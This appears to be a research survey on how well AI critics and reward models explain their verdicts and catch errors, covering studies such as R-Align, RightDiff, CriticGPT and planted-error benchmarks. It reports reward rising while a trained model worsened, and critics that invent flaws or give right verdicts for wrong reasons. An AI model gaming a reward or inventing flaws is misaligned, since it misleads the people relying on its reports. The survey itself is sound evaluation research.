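The filtering probably makes the task easier than matching everything that raters say. A rater who prefers an answer because it is "less subjective" may be reporting a real influence on the verdict, but the list leaves out that reason. It also leaves out contradictory comments. For the creative writing test, Wang and colleagues started with 350 comparisons and kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed. A single list of reasons makes most sense for these comparisons, but the test doesn't measure how well a critic handles disputed cases.

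Even a perfect score would not show that the reasons drove anyone's verdict, including the model's. In training, the model is prompted to predict which answer human experts will favour, so its list of reasons is partly a forecast of what other people would say. The section on the critic's own verdict covers whether those reasons also determine the model's verdict.

### Counting only the decisive reasons

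*R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) replaces the share of matched reasons with a pass or fail grade. A judge model reads a reference explanation, identifies the factors that decided the comparison, and checks whether the critique names them. The critique fails if it misses them, is too vague, or makes up reasons. The paper then counts how many of a model's correct verdicts come with a failed critique.

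In their example, a user froze while giving a presentation. One answer offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list, while the other lectures the user about the amygdala. A model picks the sympathetic answer because bullet points are easy to scan. Its verdict is right, but its critique fails because it doesn't mention empathy.

This test addresses two weaknesses of rationale consistency by making minor reasons matter less and letting invented ones count against the critique. Lai and colleagues also compared their judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with people doing the same task. On 53 HelpSteer3 comparisons, the judge's F1 score was 0.90, where 1 means complete agreement.

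The weak point is the source of the reference explanations. For HelpSteer3, Gemini 3 Pro merged the comments of up to three raters into one explanation. It was told to side with raters who pointed out objective errors and to give less weight to nitpicks, so the result is closer to the strongest argument for the verdict than to a record of what each rater thought. Two other datasets, RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference, record only which answer won. For these, Lai and colleagues told Gemini 3 Pro the winner and had it explain why that answer was better. Those explanations may be plausible, but they don't draw on any rater's comments.

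Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest failure rates of the models tested. On HelpSteer3, 5.6% of its correct verdicts came with a failed critique, and fewer than 2% did on each of the other two datasets. The rates for GPT-5 with extended reasoning were 11.7% on HelpSteer3 and 3.4% and 6.9% on the other two. Since Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the references and judged the critiques, its lead is weak evidence that it is better at identifying human raters' reasons.

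Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict can have more than one valid explanation, but argue that this matters little in practice. Strong models rarely fail, they say, so the reasons behind good preference data must be fairly objective. But strong models could also agree with the references because they have learned similar ideas of what a plausible explanation looks like.

The results for weaker models are more informative. RRM-32B, a specialised generative reward model, and Qwen3-14B, a general one, were almost equally accurate on HelpSteer3, at 74.7% and 74.1%. But RRM-32B's critiques failed for 59% of its right verdicts, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues then used each to train a third model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the model trained with Qwen3-14B improved on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

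Across the reward models that Lai and colleagues used in this way, verdict accuracy correlated only weakly with the trained model's performance (0.22 to 0.38). The share of comparisons with both a right verdict and a passing critique correlated much more strongly (0.92 to 0.96). However, these correlations come from only a handful of reward models, most of them versions of the same two Qwen models.

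### Separating material differences from superficial ones

*RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critique a fixed structure. The model lists the differences between the two answers, quotes evidence from each, and labels every difference material or immaterial. It turns the material ones into criteria, applies each criterion to both answers, and then decides between them. A difference is material if it makes one answer more useful, for example because the other gets a fact wrong or ignores an instruction. Length, wording and decorative formatting are immaterial unless the user asked for them or the answers are otherwise identical.

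A large Qwen model carried out these steps separately to create training examples. When it wrote the criteria, it was given the list of differences but not the answers, which made it harder to choose an answer first and then invent criteria to justify the choice. Chen and colleagues discarded any example in which the verdict disagreed with the human label or a quotation did not appear in the answer. The material differences and criteria in the remaining examples became the reference reasons for the next stage of training.

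That stage uses one-to-one matching and multiplies the score for reasons by the score for the verdict, as Wang and colleagues do. It adds a limit on the number of claims. If the reference has four reasons, only the model's first four claims count, so a nitpick among them takes a place that a matching claim could have filled. It also adds a check for accuracy. The judge sees both answers and gives zero to any claim that is not true of them, even if the claim matches a reference reason. An invented flaw therefore also takes up a place, but it does not lower the score further.

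Removing the limit raised the average number of differences the model listed from 3.3 to 8.1, and the share of right verdicts without matching reasons from 5.1% to 6.8%. Allowing one claim to match several reference reasons raised that share to 9.4%.

All three studies measured what happened on HelpSteer3 when they trained a model on verdicts alone and when they also rewarded its reasons:

| Study and measure | Before this training | Verdicts only | Verdicts and reasons |
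|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: human reasons matched | 25% | 21% | 37% |
| Lai and colleagues, smaller model: right verdicts with failed critiques | 45.8% | 44.6% | 34.6% |
| Lai and colleagues, larger model: right verdicts with failed critiques | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| Chen and colleagues: right verdicts without matching reasons | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |
| Chen and colleagues: reference reasons found | 68.3% | 54.1% | 79.6% |

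Training on verdicts alone made the reasons worse in every row except the one for Lai and colleagues' smaller model, where they hardly changed. Rewarding reasons helped every time. The finding that accurate verdicts can hide worsening reasons is fairly robust, since it holds across different scoring methods and reference lists.

The levels are not comparable between studies, including RightDiff's 79.6% and the 37% that Wang and colleagues report. Chen and colleagues used only comparisons on which the raters agreed. A Qwen model also rewrote the reference reasons into the same structure of differences and criteria that RightDiff had learned to produce from another Qwen model. RightDiff's model had also learned from many examples before the first measurement in the table.

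Chen and colleagues conclude that RightDiff is better at finding the differences that people use. This is doubtful because the labels determine in advance which differences can count. If a rater chose an answer because it had headings, a critique faithful to that rater would cite the headings, while RightDiff would normally call them immaterial and look for another reason. That may well be the better way to judge answers, but it makes the critique more likely to give a reason that should have decided the verdict than the one that did.

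### Photographs and matters of taste

These three studies rely on comparisons in which one answer often contains a definite error. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) studied photography, where there is usually no single correct critique. They collected 1,227 posts from r/photocritique, a Reddit forum where photographers ask for feedback, and kept the three highest-ranked critiques of each photo. Nine models that can process images critiqued the same photos. The human critics did not have to score the photos, so the study can show which flaws people choose to mention but can't show which ones drove a verdict.

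Models and people mostly mentioned different things in their critiques. Two human annotators rated how similar in substance the critiques were in 150 pairs, each with one human critique and one model critique. Their average rating was 2.59, on a scale where 1 is completely different, 2 is mostly different and 3 is half similar. Four language models rated the same pairs lower, with averages between 1.81 and 2.57. The human annotators gave the same rating to only 32% of pairs, though they were within one point of each other on 74%.

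People's critiques may differ from one another nearly as much as models' critiques differ from people's. Ghiasvand and colleagues did not have anyone rate pairs of human critiques in this way, but they compared the texts automatically. On two measures of shared wording, the models' critiques resembled the human critiques about as much as the human critiques resembled each other, or slightly less. On a broader measure of shared topics, the models' critiques resembled the human critiques more than the human critiques resembled each other.

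Seeing the photos contributed little to that broad similarity. When the researchers had models write critiques from the title and description alone, topic similarity was near 0.6, and seeing the photo raised it by only about 0.03 on average across the main tests. The increase was larger for the strongest models, at 0.07 for GPT-5.5 and 0.09 for Kimi K2.6. A critique can therefore cover much the same topics as a human one by following the conventions of photo criticism, with little or no information about the particular photo's flaws.

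The clearest difference was that people were more selective than the models in what they mentioned. A program searched the critiques for words connected with seven topics, such as composition, colour and mood. It found composition in 48% of human critiques and at least 97% of each model's. It found mood in 10.5% of human critiques and 61% to 83% of the models'. These figures exaggerate the gap because the program missed some comments in plain language, especially those by people. But asking the models for critiques of 30 to 60 words, close to the human average of 54, did not remove the gap.

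In covering so many points, the models sometimes neglected the photographer's question. One poster wrote that a butterfly was out of focus and asked about the composition instead. Two of the smaller models still discussed the focus first, and one of them praised the central framing, which both human critiques shown in the study advised changing. A stronger model, Qwen3.5-397B, answered the question and, like the human critics, criticized the grey background and tight cropping.

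The models' critiques differed from the human ones, but other models did not judge them less useful for it. Four language models chose which of two critiques would help the photographer more. They preferred GPT-5.5's critique to the human one in 85% to 99% of cases. For a smaller model, InternVL3-8B, that figure ranged from 9% to 81% depending on which model was judging, even though all four judged the same pairs. No photographers took part in this comparison, so it is poor evidence of what would have helped them.

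The human critiques are also a limited standard. Ghiasvand and colleagues note that they come from an online community rather than experts, and that they are often casual and incomplete. If a model's critique mentions something the commenters left out, it may still be a real flaw. In matters of taste, people also disagree about whether a flaw exists. When one poster asked whether a moody picture of a trailer was too dark, two commenters said yes and one said no. Gemma 4's answer was yes and GPT-5.5's was no, and both answers suggested lightening the shadows slightly, as one commenter had.

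Recall-based measures are poorly suited to this kind of critique. A critic that always comments on composition will cover the topic whenever a person raises it, and isn't penalized for the comment in the other half of cases, when people found something else more worth mentioning.

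## Serious errors that critiques miss

Comparing a critique with the reasons people gave cannot reveal an error that nobody mentioned. A critic that misses the doubled dose in the leaflet summary can still be faithful to a rater who also missed it, but not to one who rejected the summary because of it. Missing an error, however dangerous, therefore makes a critic less faithful only if the error affected a person's verdict.

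To judge whether a critique missed a serious error, a tester has to know that the error exists and whether it lowered anyone's verdict. Most studies establish only one of these. Some start from work that experts have marked down and check whether models mark it down too. Others insert errors into sound work and count how many the models find.

### Flaws that experts penalised and models let pass

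In *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), 48 experts graded more than 1,300 proofs that five language models had written for university-level problems. The experts scored each proof from 0 to 1, with 0.9 or higher counting as a pass, and passed 67.7% of them. Seven models then graded the same proofs using criteria the experts had refined.

The strongest judge, GPT-5.2 Pro, passed 38.0% of the proofs that the experts had failed, and the most lenient, Llama 4 Maverick, passed 74.8%. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate of 72.2% was the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes largely cancelled out. It passed 39.6% of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3% of those they had passed.

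Many of the gaps invalidated the argument. One proof about arbitrary graphs assumed the graph was finite so that its induction would end. Another assumed the correspondence it was supposed to establish and ignored the requirement that the graph be connected. Experts often took off 0.5 to 0.75 points for steps like these, while the model judges often gave partial credit for a persuasive structure. Telling GPT-5.2 Pro to penalise unproved use of advanced theorems hardly changed how well its scores matched the experts'.

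These results compare scores, so they don't show whether the judges overlooked the gaps or noticed them and thought them minor. The experts also marked where each error was, so researchers could check directly whether a judge's comments mention the same gap.

In *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026), physicians rated models' diagnostic reasoning on rare medical cases. The researchers then gave four model judges the full text of 142 outputs that the physicians had rated very low, along with the case, the physicians' scoring criteria and the correct diagnosis. In one output, the reasoning mentioned signs of a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but the final answer was a blockage in the first part of the small intestine. The physicians gave this diagnosis no credit, but the judges gave it full marks.

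GPT-4o-mini approved 47.9% of the failed outputs, the lowest rate of the four judges. HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model specialised in medicine, approved all 138 for which it returned a valid score. All four judges were small or old, so these rates are weak evidence about current models. The set also contained no good outputs, so the results cannot show whether HuatuoGPT-o1 distinguishes good answers from bad ones. But they do show that a judge can approve an answer despite having the information it needs to reject it.

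### Planting errors to count the ones missed

Neither study can detect errors that the experts also missed. A real paper or program contains an unknown number of errors, so nobody can say what share a critique leaves out. Testers can solve this problem by planting errors. If they insert 100 and the critiques name 60, the critics have missed 40. The unedited version also serves as a control, because a complaint that appears equally often in critiques of both versions is not a response to the planted error. OpenAI used inserted bugs to train its code critic, CriticGPT, which the next section discusses.

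Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, used this kind of control. They took 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing and had a model break the link between the evidence and the claims. In one paper, the claim that a speech model outperformed text-only systems and earlier speech methods was changed to say that it outperformed all existing models. They also made harmless edits, such as changing American spelling to British.

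Dycke and Gurevych then compared automatic reviews of the edited papers with reviews of the originals. A reviewer that noticed the broken reasoning should have made more comments about soundness, made fewer positive comments, or given a lower score. None of the automatic reviewers reacted significantly more to the broken reasoning than to the harmless edits. To check that their method could detect a reaction, they added a comment about the planted flaw to existing reviews and lowered the scores, and the statistical tests detected the difference.

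This method measures the general character of a review and does not check whether it mentions the planted flaw. If a review named the flaw instead of another soundness problem, its number of soundness comments would stay the same. The reviews also changed considerably after harmless edits, so a small reaction to the flaw would be hard to detect.

*ProReviewer* (2026) reused 115 of the flawed papers and counted an error as found only if the review listed it among the paper's weaknesses. Its own system found 27% of the errors. Some of the others appeared in the system's working log but not in its final review, so a critique can omit an error that the critic has already identified.

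In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) asked models to find errors rather than write a general review. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 identify the main claims of machine learning papers and insert an error that would invalidate one of them. They discarded an error if the model that inserted it could find it in a fresh attempt, or if it otherwise seemed too easy, which left 713 errors. Each tested model could return up to ten passages, with the most serious first. GPT-5 did best, with the planted error among its passages for 39.1% of papers. It ranked the planted error first for only 9.0% of papers, and no other model did better.

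The low rates partly reflect the removal of easy errors, and a model's first choice may sometimes have been an error in the original paper. But the scoring was lenient in one respect, because a model could get credit for highlighting the right passage without explaining the error.

Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, tried to measure how much each error mattered. They had a model map each of 257 papers as a network of claims, evidence and methods, then inserted a total of 1,164 contradictions at different distances from a main claim. Their own reviewing system, which wrote four reviews of each paper, caught more than 70% of the contradictions of a main claim. The share it caught generally fell with distance from the main claims.

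Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, inserted 357 errors into 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning, and graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best results vary widely between these studies:

| Study | What the system had to do | Best share of planted errors found |
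|---|---|---|
| *ProReviewer* | Write a review | 27% |
| Xi and colleagues | List up to ten errors | 39% |
| Teo and colleagues | Write four reviews | Over 70% of contradictions of a main claim |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | Write a referee report | 71% in astrophysics, 81% in machine learning |
| Litvak | Review the paper | 71% |

The last two studies used newer models, which probably explains part of the difference. But results also varied widely with the model and prompt within a single study. When Zubeldia and colleagues gave models a one-sentence request for a referee report on the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the errors and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. A 978-line prompt with detailed checking instructions raised Gemini's rate to 37.3% and barely changed GPT-5.5's. A model's failure to mention an error in a general review is therefore weak evidence that it could not have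 found the error.

The systems found contradictions of main claims, and blatant errors, more often than other errors, which is encouraging, but these errors are also easier to see. A paper usually repeats its main claim several times, so a contradiction of it conflicts with more of the text. The blatant errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted included percentages that add up to more than 100. The doubled dose in the leaflet summary is critical but hard to notice, and a scale that combines how serious an error is with how easy it is to see cannot show how well critics find such errors.

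The systems Litvak tested had particular trouble noticing missing information. Together they found 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they all missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak removed a paper's statements that its authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported every measure they took. Without these statements, a reader should ask whether the authors left out inconvenient results, but none of the systems' output raised this question.

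The best system in Litvak's test also made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. A planted error could count as found even if the critique did not present it as important. A rater who reads only the first few comments might never reach the error.

### Choosing between a sound design and a flawed one

In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise the importance of a flaw when two pieces of work differ in very little else. They started with prominent machine learning papers and had a model describe one experiment from each selected paper or set of experiments. A model then planned a methodological flaw and edited it into the description. An edit might give one method more tuning than its rival, or let a system learn from the data later used to test it.

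Several automated checks removed pairs in which the description misrepresented the paper, the edit made no difference to the experiment, or the wording revealed the edit. The researchers also removed pairs that a group of models had found easy. This left 1,858 pairs. The median description was about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2% of the text.

The models had to choose the more methodologically sound design in each pair. Each model saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose the original over the flawed version both times. A model that always picked the first design would score zero, and random guessing would score 25%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Anthropic's newer Fable 5 declined to answer some pairs and scored 79.6% on those it answered.

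Presentation order had a large effect on some models. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the original in about 66% of individual presentations, but it chose the original in both orders for only 43% of pairs. When a model was right in only one order, the original had usually come first.

Some correct choices may therefore have been luck. Ebadian and colleagues checked for this with what they call a fluke test, which covers only pairs that a model got right in exactly one order. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, compared the reasoning behind the correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. The reasoning counted as catching the flaw only if it identified the same detail, the same change to it and the same reason the change was harmful.

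The more capable models identified the flaw in more than 86% of these cases, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 in 75.7%. Across 19 models and 8,781 cases, the reasoning identified the flaw 85.5% of the time. In nearly all the other cases, it identified the right detail, but its explanation of what was wrong did not match the description of the flaw. It failed to identify any flaw only eight times. The published results do not cover Opus 5 or Fable 5. They also leave out pairs that a model got right in both orders, so they do not show how often those choices were based on the planted flaw.

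The fluke test shows that a model could usually identify the flaw on at least one reading. It doesn't show that the flaw alone determined the choice. In every case it covers, the model chose the flawed design when the order was reversed, so order may well have contributed to the verdict even though the reasoning cited the flaw. (The models usually answered once per order, so some reversals may be random variation.)

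Ebadian and colleagues also read the models' reasoning for their wrong choices. Models often identified the planted detail but treated it as a strength. In one case, a model pointed out that the flawed design gave a system information it should not have had, but called this minor and praised the disclosure. Another model preferred a flawed design because it followed common practice in the field. Models also repeated the justifications included in flawed designs.

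In one pair, the flawed design excluded certain failures from a system's win rate. The model wrote that this exclusion "raises a red flag" when the original design came first, but praised it for isolating the effect under study when the flawed design came first. A critique that repeated this praise would mention the relevant detail and still mislead its reader, so it is not enough to check whether a critique mentions a topic.

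Models did better on a set of difficult pairs when the prompt included a warning that one design contained a flaw, and better still when it named the type of flaw. Many of the errors therefore came from how the models searched for or weighed problems, not from a lack of relevant knowledge.

Most critics see only one piece of work, with no sound version beside it. Ebadian and colleagues tested this situation by having models rate each design separately from 0 to 100, and counted a pair as correct if the original got the higher average rating. Opus 5 was again the best, at 68.8%, but guessing would score 50%. Every model scored 4 to 19 percentage points lower than when it compared the two designs directly.

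Some apparent mistakes by the models may be mistakes in the benchmark. People with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, and the researchers estimate that 86% of the benchmark's pairs contain a real and consequential flaw. The rate was lower for the hardest pairs, as reviewers accepted 52 (66%) of the 79 reviewed pairs that three leading models had all failed.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

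A model that inserts an error may leave traces that make the error easier to find. When people checked 50 of the contradictions that Teo and colleagues had inserted, they judged that 34% did not follow smoothly from the surrounding sentences, though only 8% sounded obviously machine-written. The researchers' system found more than 70% of the inserted contradictions of a main claim. Among papers that authors had withdrawn because of an error, it identified the stated error in 16%, or 26% when a similar complaint was enough.

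That gap overstates the difference between planted and natural errors. Most of the withdrawn papers were in theoretical mathematics and physics, while the planted errors were in AI papers. Withdrawal notices can also be vague. The only explanation in one notice was a flaw in Lemma 9. The system's review had questioned that lemma's proof, but the stricter scoring did not count this as a match.

*RTLReviewBench* (2026) made a closer comparison, using code that describes digital circuits. Twelve models reviewed the same 42 designs with two kinds of bug: simple changes inserted into correct code, such as a swapped operator, and natural bugs that language models had produced when writing the code themselves. The reviewers missed 9 of 504 inserted bugs and 28 of 504 natural ones. A swapped operator may stand out more than a natural bug, which is part of code that a model generated to look right.

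Natural errors are not always harder to find. *DataTrace* (2026) tested models on faults in systems that process data, and GPT-5 correctly identified the cause of 43% of inserted faults and 70% of real ones. The types of fault also differed, with many structural faults among the inserted ones, while the real ones were almost all logic mistakes that produced no visible error. The percentages are rough because there were only ten real incidents. Still, the two comparisons gave opposite results, so nobody can correct a score on inserted errors by assuming that real errors are harder to find.

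The score also depends on the mix of errors. Litvak drew planted errors evenly from a list of categories and notes that nobody knows how common each category is in published papers. The best system's score of 71 out of 100 understates how well it would do in practice if deletions are rare, and overstates it if they are common.

### Would a planted flaw change a human verdict?

Even a realistic planted flaw may not be one that drives human judgments. Xi and colleagues cite controlled studies in which expert reviewers missed major errors and still recommended accepting the paper. A critic that missed the same errors would not have misrepresented those reviewers' judgment.

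People may also notice a planted flaw and not object to it. When the reviewers of Tampered ML rejected a pair, they usually agreed that the edit had changed the method, but not that it had made the experiment clearly worse. Some saw the edit as a legitimate alternative, or as a trade-off that depended on details the description left out. Dycke and Gurevych's human annotators agreed only weakly with one another about whether an edit made the paper less sound, although they judged that 90% of the edits did. They disagreed, for example, about whether adding "significant" to a claim was an error.

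These checks establish whether a flaw is real, but they also make it much easier to notice than in ordinary reading. In Tampered ML, reviewers first compared the two designs with the differences highlighted, without knowing which was the original. They then read a description of the intended flaw before deciding whether the pair was valid. A rater who saw only one design, with nothing highlighted, might never have noticed the edit.

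Planted flaws would suit a test of whether a critique is faithful to raters, meaning that it identifies the flaws that drove their judgments, because the original can serve as the version without the flaw. Testers could have one group of raters judge the original and another judge the flawed version, without telling either group about the edit. If the flawed version got lower marks, the flaw would have driven at least some of the verdicts, and a critique that omitted it would leave out something that mattered to those raters. If the marks were the same, the flaw might still be serious, but omitting it would not make the critique unfaithful to them.

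## Nitpicks and invented flaws

A critic can catch more serious errors by making more comments, but many of the extra comments will be trivial or false. The best system in Litvak's test made dozens of comments on each paper, so a reader would have to sort through all of them.

Critics also find fault because users ask them to. Users ask whether or not the work has flaws, and the critic usually names some. Saunders and colleagues required their critic to do so. Current models can report that they found no flaws, but they often name some anyway.

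### Criticism on demand

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked six models to write a statistical review of each of a set of short claims like those an analyst might post in a workplace chat. Some claims were sound, while others included a number that the study described could not have produced. All six models criticized every claim, so readers could not tell from the presence of criticism whether a claim was flawed.

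Pradhan and Goley therefore counted how often a critique of a flawed claim named the specific flaw instead of raising general concerns. The last column shows the range across the six models.

| Impossible number | Why it is impossible | Critiques that named the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03% for customer retention, from a sample of 2,400 | An interval this narrow would need a sample of millions | 95% to 100% |
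| A correlation of 0.97 between virus levels in wastewater and clinical cases | Neither measurement is reliable enough for them to agree so closely | 20% to 97% |
| A p-value of 0.00003 from an advertising test in 14 regions | There are only 3,432 ways to split 14 regions in half, so this test cannot give a value below about 0.0003 | 0% to 23% |

In the advertising case, even the best model usually objected to a flawed claim without identifying the flaw. A test that only checked whether the model objected would have counted those objections as correct. The complaints about sound claims were not necessarily false, since a short chat message leaves out much that a reviewer could fairly ask about.

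More specific instructions did not solve the problem. In another experiment, the models had to combine conflicting figures from four people into one estimate. Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence on a scale from 0, where the model followed the others, to 1, where it adopted the analyst's figure. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 exactly which statistical checks to make, the analyst's influence fell by 0.45 when the statistics were impossible, but also by 0.30 when they were valid. They call this blanket scepticism, which is slightly too harsh because the drop was larger for impossible statistics. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4.

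Asking a critic to explain its verdicts can also make it harsher. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, had five models judge whether short programs met a written requirement. Some prompts asked only for a verdict, while others also asked for an explanation and a fix. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, averages their results and reports that the models rejected 41.9% of the supposedly correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when also asked for an explanation and a fix. When Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models and the same scoring, the rates were 14.9% and 20.3%.

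Many of these rejections turned out to be right. Farrag first removed programs that failed stronger tests, which left 424 that counted as correct. Further checks found real defects in 79 of those, such as wrong results for very large numbers. With the labels corrected, the models wrongly rejected 3.7% of correct programs when giving only a verdict and 5.9% when also explaining and fixing. These rates may be slightly too low, because Farrag looked for defects mainly in programs that a model had rejected. In 29 of 39 newly confirmed cases, a model that rejected the program had named the actual defect, so a flaw that looks invented may be real but missing from the labels.

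Invented flaws can do damage if someone acts on them. The models proposed 121 fixes for programs that still counted as correct after all the checks, and 35 of the edited programs failed their tests or did not run.

### CriticGPT

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) explains why a single rating is not enough to evaluate a critique, using the example of two critiques of the same faulty program. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes two minor complaints, both true. The paper studied CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to quote parts of a program and comment on what was wrong with them. The model is long out of date, but the paper's method for measuring critiques is still useful.

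For most of the training data, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They then explained each bug in writing, as if they had caught it while reviewing someone else's work. They also had access to a critic and were supposed to confirm that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs harder to find.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered program, three by models and one assembled from the contractor's own explanations. They rated each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it covered every clear and severe problem (its comprehensiveness), whether it contained a nitpick, whether it contained an invented problem, and how concise it was. They also rated how good it was overall compared with the other three. The ratings for nitpicks and invented problems covered only whether there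 was at least one, so they did not distinguish a critique with one nitpick from one with ten.

McAleese and colleagues then trained CriticGPT with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, using a reward model that learned to predict only the overall rating. They had told the contractors to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, but each contractor had to decide how to weigh these qualities.

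Having a known bug to check for made contractors' ratings more consistent. They agreed much more often on whether a critique had caught the inserted bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained a nitpick. They also often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when the code was an ordinary low-rated answer. They agreed more when they had a description of an inserted bug. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests, and McAleese and colleagues suspect inconsistent ratings were the reason.

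Nitpicking is hard to measure because whether a criticism is too minor to mention depends on who is judging, more so than whether a critique names a particular flaw, which people can check fairly reliably. One of CriticGPT's published critiques shows the difficulty. The task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a directory called "/safedir". CriticGPT correctly pointed out that the program checked only how the file's path began, so it could also open files in a directory with a similar name. It then objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the task had never mentioned writing to them. It phrased both comments as security warnings.

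### The trade-off between coverage and false claims

After training, the researchers used a search procedure to produce longer critiques. It forced CriticGPT to start a new comment by quoting another part of the program, generated several continuations, kept the two that the reward model scored highest, and repeated the process. This gave 28 candidate critiques for each program. The procedure then chose the one with the highest total of

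reward score + b × number of comments,

where b is a bonus for each comment. Suppose one candidate has two comments and a reward score of 2.0, and another has five comments and a score of 1.4. (These numbers are invented.) With b = 0.1, the totals are 2.2 and 1.9, so the short critique wins. With b = 0.3, they are 2.6 and 2.9, so the long one wins, even though the reward model prefers the short one.

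Raising the bonus made critiques more comprehensive but also added nitpicks and invented bugs. Similarly, models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones. McAleese and colleagues do not know which balance between the two would produce the best training data, because collecting new verdicts and training a new model for each setting was too expensive.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to other contractors' in 63% of comparisons on programs with naturally occurring bugs. But the human critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. CriticGPT produced fewer than ChatGPT, though McAleese and colleagues still considered its rate quite high.

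Teams of a contractor and CriticGPT did better on this trade-off. The contractor received CriticGPT's critique as a draft and could delete, edit or add comments. Contractors often deleted comments and less often added them. The teams' critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own but had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, a combination that no setting of the search achieved without a person. Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to purely human ones in 60% of comparisons, no more often than they preferred CriticGPT's own, so an overall rating can miss a reduction in false claims.

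The trade-off applies to a given critic, and a better critic can improve on both sides of it. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI researchers describe a later code reviewer that can open the rest of a project and run its code. With this access, GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than when it saw only the lines that had changed. Among the models Farrag tested, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of the programs labelled correct when it had to explain and fix, compared with 18.6% for the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. (These figures use the labels before the final corrections, so some of the rejections were justified.)

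### Why most objections can be false alarms

Both of CriticGPT's main test sets consisted of programs with known bugs. Such tests cannot measure how often a critic objects to correct work, which can matter more in ordinary use than the share of bugs it catches.

Take an invented critic that objects to 90% of flawed programs and 20% of sound ones. A team gives it 1,000 programs, 50 of which are flawed. It objects to 45 of the flawed programs and 190 of the 950 sound ones, so only 45 of its 235 objections, or 19%, concern a program with anything wrong with it. If 500 of the programs were flawed, it would object to 450 flawed programs and 100 sound ones, and 82% of its objections would concern flawed programs. In general, if p is the share of work that is flawed, s is the share of flawed work the critic objects to, and f is the share of sound work it objects to, then

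share of objections that concern flawed work = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

This is an upper limit on the share of correct objections, because a critic can also object to a flawed program for the wrong reason, as the models did with the advertising test.

Farrag did the same calculation with measured rates. If 10 of every 100 programs are buggy, a model that explains and fixes will reject 9.9 buggy programs and 5.3 correct ones, so about 35% of its rejections are false alarms. If 30 are buggy, the share falls to about 12%. With the uncorrected labels, the shares are 59% and 27%. The problem will get worse as models write better code, unless critics' false-alarm rates fall as fast as the number of bugs.

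### How developers respond to AI reviewers

Software teams now use AI reviewers to comment on proposed changes before they become part of the program. Published figures for how often developers act on these comments range from under 1% to over 70%, partly because researchers count different things.

*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) looked for later edits that addressed the review comments. Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, measured how much of reviewers' suggested code ended up in 300 open-source projects. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, classified developers' written replies to CodeRabbit, a popular tool. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, counted comments marked as resolved.

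| Source | What counted | AI comments | Human comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* | A later edit addressed the comment | 0.9% to 19.2% | 60% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The suggested code entered the program | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply accepted the comment | 36.4% | Not studied |
| Trębacz and colleagues | The author changed the code in response | 52.7% | Not studied |
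| Cynthia and colleagues | Someone marked the comment as resolved | 54.8% to 72.9% | Not studied |

The highest figures come from the weakest criterion. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that applying an edit, closing a discussion and repairing the fault are different outcomes. A developer can mark a comment as resolved just to get rid of it. A discussion can also stay open after the developer has accepted the comment or dealt with the problem, as Cynthia and colleagues found in 114 of the 470 open discussions they read.

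Developers may act on a comment even when the flaw it describes is unimportant. In the study by Cynthia and colleagues, the best predictor of whether developers resolved a comment was whether it included replacement code that they could apply directly. A comment about a nitpick that takes one click to fix may therefore be resolved more often than one about a serious design flaw that would take a week. None of these figures measures whether a flaw affected anyone's decision to accept or reject the change.

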